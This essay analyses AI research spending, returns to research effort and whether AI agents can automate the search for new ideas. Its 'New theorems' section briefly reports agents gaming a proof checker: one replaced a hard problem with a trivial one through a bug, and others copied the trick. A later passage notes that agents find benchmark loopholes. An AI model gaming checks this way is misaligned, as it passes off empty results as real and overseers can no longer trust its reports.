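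Epoch then estimated what the released models had cost. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive one, it multiplied the number of chips in the cluster by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values together give about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. For the smaller models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into a cost.

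All the final training runs together came to about $500 million. OpenAI's spending on computation in 2024 was therefore roughly

- $4.5 billion for everything else in R&D, about two-thirds of the total;
- $0.5 billion for final training runs, about 7%;
- $1.8 billion for serving users, a little over a quarter.

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last three months of the year are projected. The main result is unlikely to change, because even if GPT-4.5 cost the full $1.2 billion, that run would have taken less than a quarter of the R&D budget.

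Not all of the $4.5 billion went to looking for new ideas. Epoch AI describes it as spending on scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. Before a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run, it will want to try its settings on smaller models. These trials are research, but their purpose is to find the best version of something the company has already decided to build. OpenAI classed $2 billion of its spending as research and $3 billion as training, which might suggest that at most 40% went to exploratory work, but nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two categories.

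### Companies founded to try something else

Several well-known researchers have left large laboratories to work on alternatives, and investors have given them a lot of money. Transformer is the source for all the sums except the figure for Safe Superintelligence.

| Company | Money raised | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Over $1 billion | World models that predict the effects of actions |
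| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Over $1 billion, April 2026 | Reinforcement learning from experience, without human data |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | $1 billion in 2026, at a reported value of $5 billion | World models, including interactive video |
| Odyssey | $310 million, at a value of $1.45 billion | General-purpose world models |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | $13.5 million, March 2026 | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning |
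| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | Reportedly about $3 billion by April 2025 | Superintelligence, by methods it has not disclosed |

The total is about $3.3 billion without Safe Superintelligence and about $6.3 billion with it. Neither AMI Labs nor Ineffable Intelligence expects to sell anything soon, so both are free to look for something that doesn't work yet. The money has gone overwhelmingly to people who still believe in large neural networks. Cao's company, the only one in the list that starts from explicit symbols, has raised about a seventy-fifth as much as either AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence.

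Not all of this money pays for a search for general AI. World Labs and Odyssey make systems that generate interactive video, which may become useful products for games or for training robots without changing how anyone builds a general system. World Labs says that such a model shows "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's chief executive, compares today's world models to GPT-2, and Transformer points out that a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take far more data. The right data is scarce, so startups are applying scaling to this different kind of model by paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads.

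Labels will also become less reliable. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. A count of such companies a year from now could rise mostly because more companies use the name, rather than because more of them are working on alternatives.

The large laboratories look for alternatives too. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 to build large models that simulate the world, and Meta later hired away Tim Brooks, who had led that work. Microsoft is in the early stages of building models that generate game environments in real time. None of these companies publishes what it spends on such projects.

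Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks that the growth in researchers will bring the next paradigm sooner, but he also thinks that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If he is right about the laboratories, most of their new researchers are working on something else and do little to bring the next paradigm sooner. The hiring of Shazeer suggests that laboratories are more willing to pursue new paradigms than Alexander thinks, but most of their effort may still go to other work.

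### A rough estimate of the share

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) had a combined computing capacity of about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 28% of that and Anthropic 19%.

1. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation in 2026. If half goes to R&D, as in 2025, that is $25 billion. Dividing by OpenAI's 28% gives about $88 billion for all five.
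2. Anthropic's $5.9 billion for half a year becomes about $12 billion for a full one. Dividing by its 19% gives about $61 billion.
3. For the new companies, a low figure is $3.3 billion spent over three years, or $1.1 billion a year. A high one is $6.3 billion spent over two years, or about $3.2 billion a year.
4. The share of R&D that the five laboratories devote to fundamentally different methods is unknown. Suppose it is between 1% and 10%.

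The low estimate of the overall share is then

(1.1 + 0.01 × 88) / (88 + 1.1) ≈ 2%,

and the high estimate is

(3.2 + 0.10 × 61) / (61 + 3.2) ≈ 15%.

The fourth step is a guess, and at the high end it accounts for about two-thirds of the result. The estimate also leaves out salaries at the large laboratories, most Chinese developers and all universities. Academics are free to study strange ideas but have few chips to test them on, so the share of researchers looking for something new is probably larger than the share of money spent looking for it.

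Between 2% and 15% of the budget is roughly $2 billion to $9 billion a year, which can pay for a serious search for new ideas. For comparison, all of OpenAI's R&D computation in 2024, including GPT-4.5, cost about $5 billion.

### Did language models crowd out everything else?

Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes François Chollet's 2024 claim that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". His reasons were that excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from other approaches, and that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best work.

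The estimate of five or ten lost years is hard to defend. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even if all work on alternatives had stopped that day, the field would have lost about two years of it by the end of 2024. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 gives about four years. The higher estimate assumes that most of the harm was still to come, for example because a generation of students had learned only one way of doing things. That could be true, but it would make the estimate a forecast, and whether it holds depends on what people have done since.

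The effort spent looking for new ideas is total research effort multiplied by the share that looks for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share fell from 20% to 5% while the total grew tenfold, from 1 unit to 10. The effort spent looking would have risen from 0.2 units to 0.5, or 2.5 times as much. The search for new ideas shrinks only if the share falls by a larger factor than the total grows.

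Funding for research into new ideas probably hasn't fallen. Investors would hardly have given LeCun or Silver a billion dollars in 2015 to work for years without a product, and they will now in large part because language models have succeeded. It is less clear whether the number of people looking for new ideas has fallen. If the total number of researchers has only tripled since 2015, and the share looking for new ideas has dropped from 20% to 5%, fewer people are looking now than then. No one seems to have counted them, but it would be cheap to survey researchers about what fraction of their time goes to methods unrelated to language models.

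The boom has also made computation easier to get. At Epoch's middle price of about $2 an hour, renting one H100 for a year costs roughly $17,500. If AMI Labs spent its first billion dollars on nothing else, it could rent about 57,000 of them for a year, more than half as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The networks that LeCun favors run on the same chips and software as language models. But supply is tight, and small companies have to bid against buyers like Anthropic, which says in its prospectus that customers want more computation than it can get, according to Tom's Hardware.

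Chollet's complaint about secrecy has held up better. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it a year later. If Google had kept the design secret, the field might have waited much longer for a language model worth scaling. Today a company in Google's position has strong reasons not to publish. Epoch AI points out that if most R&D spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns what works can get the same result for a fraction of the cost.

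Secrecy also means that total spending overstates how much the field explores. If five laboratories each spend $100 million on the same approach, find that it fails and tell nobody, they will have spent $500 million on a result they could all have learned from one published $100 million project. A startup that later has the same idea will have to pay to test it again.

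## Does more research spending bring large discoveries sooner?

Duplicated work is one reason why doubling research spending may not double the number of discoveries. Economists allow for it in an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found. A common form is

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ,

where A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort and θ is a constant.

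The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of the added researchers repeat others' work. With λ = 0.5, ten times the effort multiplies the rate of ideas by 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. Past ideas can provide tools for the search, which makes φ positive, but they can also use up the easy discoveries, which makes φ negative. With φ = −1, a 3.2-fold increase in the stock of ideas cancels the 3.2-fold gain.

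"Harder to find" has a second meaning, which is the usual one in this literature. Economists often let A stand for a level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and count as one idea whatever raises A by a fixed percentage. The rate of ideas is then the growth rate of A:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β), with β = 1 − φ.

By this definition, ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1. If φ is 0.8, for example, past progress helps researchers add transistors, but each doubling of the transistor count still takes more effort than the last.

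### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effort spent on it. Effort is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace (35% a year) hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, while research effort at the main semiconductor firms and equipment makers rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971. Other ways of counting industry spending give factors between 8 and 26 instead of 18.

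| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 times higher | 41 times lower | 3.4 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 18 times higher | 18 times lower | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23 times higher | 52 times lower | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6 times higher | 12 times lower | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 times higher | 1.7 times higher | −0.9 |
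| Cancer survival, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14 times higher | 5 times lower | Not comparable |

Chips have one of the steepest falls in research productivity in the table, but the smallest positive β. Their research productivity fell so far because effort grew quickly and chips improved enormously, even though each doubling made the next only a little harder. The ratio λ/β measures the return to research. If effort rises tenfold once and then stays there, progress returns to its original speed by the time A has grown by a factor of 10^(λ/β). Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, which makes the ratio 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the US economy. The gain in speed would last until chips were 100,000 times as dense, but only until the economy's productivity had doubled.

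Astral Codex Ten claims that growing numbers of researchers usually offset the increasing difficulty of research, so the time between advances stays about constant. Moore's law fits this very well, but its pace held only because research effort kept growing by almost 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

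Their cancer results include an exception that may matter for a young field. Years of life saved per clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell sharply. Ideas can apparently get easier to find for a while after a field acquires new tools.

### Is the effort responsible for the progress?

The idea production function assumes that research effort causes progress, which is hard to prove when both have risen over time. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed data on the US economy in *Estimating Idea Production* and found a correlation of 0.974 between the level of technology and the number of researchers. As a result, 67 years of data were about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent years would have been. They could not statistically rule out that λ was zero, in which case the number of researchers would make no difference.

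Erdil and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, which would be a strange one. They say the belief that more researchers produced more growth has to come from outside the data. They also cite a review of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on λ. It could even exceed 1 if researchers in a larger field learn more from one another.

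Choosing what to count as research effort is also difficult. Volunteers have constantly improved Stockfish, a free chess program, since 2013, mostly in small steps. In 2020 its efficiency jumped when its developers added a neural network designed by people who wrote programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Counting the people who worked on Stockfish would not explain that jump. A large idea can easily come from outside the field that needs it, and spending within that field then does little to bring it closer.

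### What AI research gets for its effort

For software in general, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a return to research effort of 1.25, based on Erdil and colleagues' results for fields such as computer vision and chess. At that rate, research effort growing by 10% a year would sustain efficiency gains of about 12.5% a year. The same growth in effort would then produce much faster progress in software than in the economy as a whole, though the model's range for β spans roughly a factor of ten.

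Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to estimate the return for the leading AI laboratories. In steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is an average of the growth in staff and in computation, weighted by what each costs. They collect the available numbers but consider them weak. A rough calculation from those numbers goes as follows:

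1. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, say 2.5-fold, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.
2. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Weighting the growth rates (in logarithms) by one-third and two-thirds gives research effort growing about threefold a year.
3. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
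4. If they become ten times as efficient, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the return is about 2.1. If the figure is 1.5 times, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, it is about 0.4.

The result ranges from little better than the figure for the US economy to well above the estimate for software in general, so we can't yet infer much about the pace of progress from the growth in spending.

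The calculation also attributes the effects of a 2017 discovery to current staff, because much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from the transformer's growing advantage over older networks. A return of 1 or 2 could therefore accurately describe the past decade and still be almost no help in predicting how soon those staff will make another discovery as important as the transformer.

### People without chips

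Another uncertainty is whether additional researchers can do much without additional computation for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They split research effort into computation K and labor L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight on computation, and σ measures how easily researchers and computation can replace each other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing better small experiments. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits how much the other can add. Suppose a laboratory starts with equal amounts of both inputs, equally weighted, then hires ten times as many researchers but buys no chips. With σ = 2.58, effective research effort rises about 4.6 times. With σ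 = 0.5, it rises about 1.8 times, and no amount of hiring could more than double it. With σ close to zero, it barely rises.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how far the companies shifted toward computation as it became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which makes people and chips good substitutes. But near-frontier experiments need more computation as the largest models grow, so a laboratory with ten times the chips may not be able to run more of them than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

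The data are hardly enough to choose between the two answers, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computation went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third as much as went to training. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant over time, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their first estimate depends on how they calculated the price of computation. With a different calculation, σ fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. They describe the results of that check as qualitatively similar, which seems to understate the change. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

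*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a position in between. It sets σ at 1 and gives labor a weight of 0.7, because salaries make up about 70% of research spending in general. Ten times as many people with the same equipment would then provide about five times the research effort (10^0.7). AI companies spend a much smaller share on staff. At MiniMax, where staff cost about a third as much as research computation, the weight on labor would be about a quarter, and ten times as many people would provide only about 1.8 times the effort (10^0.25). In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still left the limits set by experimental computation to future research.

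The record for large discoveries is more encouraging than the estimate near zero. Training AlexNet took less than a week on two graphics processors, and training the largest of the original transformer models took three and a half days on eight. Any leading laboratory could now run thousands of tests of that size, so a shortage of chips would hardly prevent it from finding a similar idea. Chips become scarce later, when a laboratory has to show that the idea still works at a hundred times the size and must take the chips from a project that already earns money.

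### Crowded fields

All these estimates are of average progress, which large discoveries may not follow. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation could be wrong if the whole increase in research went into improving existing products, while the number of people trying to invent entirely new kinds of product stayed the same. The search for new kinds could then be as productive per person as ever. They think this is unlikely for the economy, since they see no reason why that number would stay the same as the population grew. This is more plausible in AI, where companies have had a very profitable design to improve.

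More pessimistically, crowding itself may keep new ideas from gaining attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000, so the ranking changed much less in the larger subject.

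They suggest two reasons. One is that readers who can't keep up judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors present their ideas as extensions of famous ones. The other is that when too many ideas arrive at once, none holds people's attention long enough to spread. Papers that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to do so in small fields but less than a year in the largest ones, which suggests that a paper in a very large field either becomes famous right away or never does.

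Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive when later papers cite it without citing the work it builds on. The share of papers in the top 5% for disruption was 8.8% in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6% in fields with 10,000, and 0.6% in fields with 100,000.

Larger fields still produced more highly disruptive papers, despite the sharp fall in percentage. Multiplying the percentages by the number of papers gives about 88, 360 and 600 a year. If the number of papers stands in for research effort, a hundredfold increase in effort produced about seven times as many disruptive papers, or a λ of about 0.42. Most of the gain came in the first tenfold increase, and λ was only about 0.22 in the second. AI, with about 242,000 publications in 2023, is already beyond the upper end of this range.

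That λ is only a rough guide. Fields tend to grow as they mature, and Chu and Evans found that field size has an effect beyond the passage of time, but they can't rule out other causes. A typical paper in the top 5% is also a much smaller advance than the transformer.

There is good reason to think AI suffers less from crowding than most fields of its size. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the hypothesis very plausible except for breakthroughs that a single researcher or a small laboratory can check, such as deep learning. AlexNet won a public contest by more than ten percentage points, so researchers didn't need years of argument to be persuaded. An idea that beats a benchmark right away will probably still spread quickly, but one that looks worse than existing methods until somebody scales it up has to compete for attention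 with a couple of hundred thousand other papers.

Team size may matter as well as field size. In a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that small teams were more likely to disrupt earlier work, while large teams tended to develop it. AI's history fits this, since AlexNet had three authors, the 2014 attention paper had three and the transformer paper had eight. But small teams may choose riskier problems, in which case dividing a department of 300 into groups of three wouldn't make it more inventive. Still, the finding suggests that a billion dollars spent on one project produces fewer surprising results than the same money spread over many small ones.

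### A decline that may be a database error

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had been getting less disruptive for decades. If so, the growth of science would have been accompanied by a falling share of work that changes direction. Their measure, the CD index, is

CD = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. If the numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the index is 0.4. The index can be at most 1.

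A paper with no references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because N_B and N_R are both zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found many such records in the data. About 970,000 papers and 140,000 patents had a score of exactly 1. A fault in the plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, but they remained in the main analysis. When Holst and colleagues checked random samples of the records with no references, they found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did list references in the original document, which the database had failed to record.

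As such errors became rarer, the average score fell. Without the records that score 1, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random and got nearly the same decline. A real change in how scientists work could not explain the decline in the shuffled data.

The reported decline is therefore weak evidence that science has become less inventive. Chu and Evans applied a similar index to one of the same databases, so their disruption figures may be partly wrong for the same reason. Their finding that the most-cited papers in large fields stay the most cited is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the index.

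### The bomb and the thinking computer

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a government successfully buying a breakthrough, but the principle of the bomb was already known when the US Army took charge in 1942. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and physicists explained the result within weeks. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need a fairly small amount of uranium-235.

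The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, most of it on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. Nobody knew which way of separating uranium would work best, so the project paid for several at the same time. In 1944 its scientists learned that the plutonium from their reactors would not work in the simple bomb design they had planned, and they had to develop a much more difficult one, which they tested successfully in July 1945. The money paid for real inventions, but the inventors knew what they were trying to make and could measure whether they were getting closer.

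Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982, when the Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. The project chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules from which the machine draws conclusions, and planned to run such programs on many processors at once. It spent roughly $400 million over about ten years. Its engineers knew how to build parallel machines for logic programs, and the ones they built ran those programs fast. The machines did not become intelligent, and few people outside the project used them.

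The project lacked a principle that connected fast logic to general intelligence. The 1986 paper that made backpropagation well known came out less than halfway through the project, but by then the money, staff and hardware were all committed to logic.

Two cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule. The American project was also many times larger after adjusting for inflation, but more money probably wouldn't have helped Japan, because faster logic machines would have had the same problem.

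Building ever larger language models resembles the Manhattan Project in one respect, since developers know the method and can measure the improvement. The search for a missing idea looks more like the Fifth Generation project, because LeCun, Sutton, Byrnes and the neurosymbolic researchers disagree about what is missing. But Japan's ministry mainly funded one diagnosis, while today's investors are funding several. If ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with 5% if all ten depend on the same idea.

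The comparison changes if the missing idea has already been published, as attention and backpropagation had been before they became decisive. Researchers would then need to test many candidates at a reasonable scale, and more funding would help a lot with that.

### What the money can and can't do

Funding should help most when researchers have plausible candidate solutions, can tell quickly whether one works, and lack only the people or machines to try them. It should help much less when nobody can say what a solution would look like, or when the key step has to come from another field. Some of the money will also go to higher pay for the same researchers.

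Suppose λ for large discoveries is about 0.4, close to the value implied by Chu and Evans's figures. Since 2015, AI research has grown perhaps threefold in people and a hundredfold or more in computation. Large discoveries should then arrive about 1.6 times as fast as in 2015 if people matter most (3^0.4), or about 6.3 times as fast if experiments matter most (100^0.4). These rough estimates leave out any increase in difficulty, and a fall of little more than a third in research productivity would cancel the smaller gain. They also assume that the search for new ideas grew as fast as the field, which is doubtful for people and more likely for computation.

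The lower figure seems more accurate for coming up with the idea, since the decisive experiments of the past ran on a handful of processors. The higher figure is more plausible for recognizing a good idea that already exists, because a laboratory with a hundred times as much computing power can test old proposals at sizes their inventors could not.

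## Could AI systems that do research find the missing idea?

Estimates based on the number of researchers assume that research labor comes from people, who take decades to grow up and train. If AI agents (language models that work through long tasks with software tools) can do research, a company can add research labor about as fast as it can add computers.

Genewein and colleagues compare this with the 18-fold growth in researchers that kept Moore's law going. A company might start twenty times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI system falls fourfold a year, so after about two years eighteen copies would cost as much as one does now.

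If λ for large discoveries is about 0.4, as the rough estimate from citation data suggests, twenty times the research effort would make them come 3.3 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times as fast from the growth in human researchers since 2015. This assumes that each AI copy can do everything a human researcher does, including coming up with the idea.

### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which relies on the company's own measurements, reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor.

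If an agent did as much research in a workday as a person does, OpenAI would have 4.1 times the research labor of its staff alone, and large discoveries would come about 1.8 times as fast (4.1^0.4). The real gain is probably smaller, because the labor figure is based on how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

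Anthropic publishes a different measure: the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the trend is more informative than the level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Leading a project under supervision may not count as substantial automation, but the increase over six months makes the threshold look closer.

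The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude produces more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If agents take over a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If AI agents take over the tasks that fill 80% of research time, even infinitely fast agents make research only five times as fast. If the remaining 20% includes thinking of the new idea, thinking of it takes as long as before.

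### Executing, searching and forming a concept

How much agents can help depends on what people specify in advance. An agent executes a known program when it has a goal and a method, as when it reproduces a published result. It searches a defined space when it has a score to improve but must find the method, as in tuning an attention mechanism. Forming a new concept, as attention was in 2014, is harder because nobody has said what a solution would look like.

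Agents have become very good at carrying out known research programs. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates were roughly 20% in 2024 and that the benchmark was saturated fifteen months later.

The results of a search depend partly on how much people have already found. Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one and some of the stronger model's ability goes unused. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, nine agents closed 97% of the resulting performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

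METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had already made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4.4% each. METR estimated that a further 1% took a person roughly 16 hours, most of them spent on ideas that didn't work. The AI models started from a highly optimized version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions.

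Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several prominent researchers think agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. This is discouraging for the search for a missing idea, because that idea may well be a new architecture or training method.

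Improving only the easy parts also has diminishing returns. Suppose that training has two necessary steps that use equal resources, and that agents make one of them 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on the improved step adds almost nothing.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Testing whether an AI system can form new concepts requires a research question that doesn't come with a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two such questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the structure of language models' personas and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data encounters data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had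 six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely on their own. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The experts rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

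The agents had started well, with hypotheses similar to the original researchers' first attempts. But on the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration, got some positive results from its first method and stopped exploring after five hours. On the other question, a few signals from inside the model failed in small tests, and the agent concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

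Giving up so early would be a serious weakness in a search for a large discovery, because a good idea can look unimpressive until somebody scales it up. Running a thousand agents wouldn't help much if they all dropped the right idea for the same reason.

A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft and noticed many of the faults that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If such a reviewer can tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, which might improve the agents' judgment. But both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would accept a good paper or would reject anything.

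Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in the setup less likely. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the result could soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much of the laboratories' progress depends on such open-ended questions. If most of it comes from improving known scores, agents could speed up AI progress a great deal without being able to write a good paper.

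### New theorems

AI systems have come closer to original research in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. One is OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force. According to the proof, these equations can break down after a finite time. The list also includes a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

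These results are at different stages of verification. Many of the manuscripts, and the proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. The refutations are still candidates and shouldn't count as discoveries until specialists have checked them.

Even a Lean proof needs some human checking, because the formal statement may differ from the intended theorem and the checking software can be faulty. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where one agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organizers.

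Most of this work is closer to search than to concept formation, because a conjecture is an exact statement of what to prove and a checker can verify that the proof is complete. The distinction isn't sharp, since a difficult proof may need a new concept. If mathematicians find methods in these manuscripts that they can use on other problems, that would be good evidence that language models can form concepts. A correct proof alone is weaker evidence, because it may combine known techniques in a very long argument that no person had the patience to try.

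Research on general AI has no equivalent of a precisely stated conjecture, but good benchmarks could partly fill that role. A good benchmark for lasting learning, for example, would turn some of the problem into a search, which would make agents much more useful. Designing one is difficult because agents under strong pressure to raise a score tend to find loopholes in the benchmark.

### Can a system invent what it lacks?

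AI systems may be unable to find the missing idea because they lack it themselves. If current models can't form new concepts, running a million copies would only produce more recombinations of old ones. Genewein and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which they call the abstraction barrier. Their coauthor Alexander Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because that requires an agent that experiences the world and can connect physical reality to symbols. Current models take in concepts that people have already put into words. If he is right, their rapid progress on benchmarks might show how well they have mastered human knowledge but give little indication that they will go beyond it.

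The report illustrates this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes only the science from before Newton. That model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably right, but no person made that leap either. Physicists took more than two centuries after Newton, with the help of many new instruments and experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step and then build on it. Byrnes's argument applies here too, since he claims that a model with fixed weights cannot keep building new concepts on top of earlier ones.

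The barrier should also be lower in AI research than in physics. A physical theory has to agree with experiments, and physical processes limit how fast those can run. AI researchers study software, which an agent can inspect, change and run itself. Large training runs still take time and chips, but an agent doesn't need a body to test a new learning rule.

Designing an ability is different from having it. A language model can write a chess program that plays better than the model does, and in principle a model with fixed weights could write the training code for one that keeps learning. The objection is strong only if inventing the method requires the missing ability. LeCun's proposal probably doesn't require it, since a model could help design a system that learns physics from video without being good at physics itself. Continual learning is a harder case, because inventing a new kind of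 learning algorithm may take months of building up unfamiliar concepts.

Even then, a human researcher could supply the concept and leave the agents to test it. Genewein and colleagues note that if neural networks as we know them are insufficient, AI systems well short of general AI may still speed up the search for a replacement. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports this division of labor, because the agents were strong at engineering and weak at judgment. A researcher who spends four-fifths of her time on engineering could try up to five times as many ideas if agents took all of it over, provided she had enough ideas and chips.

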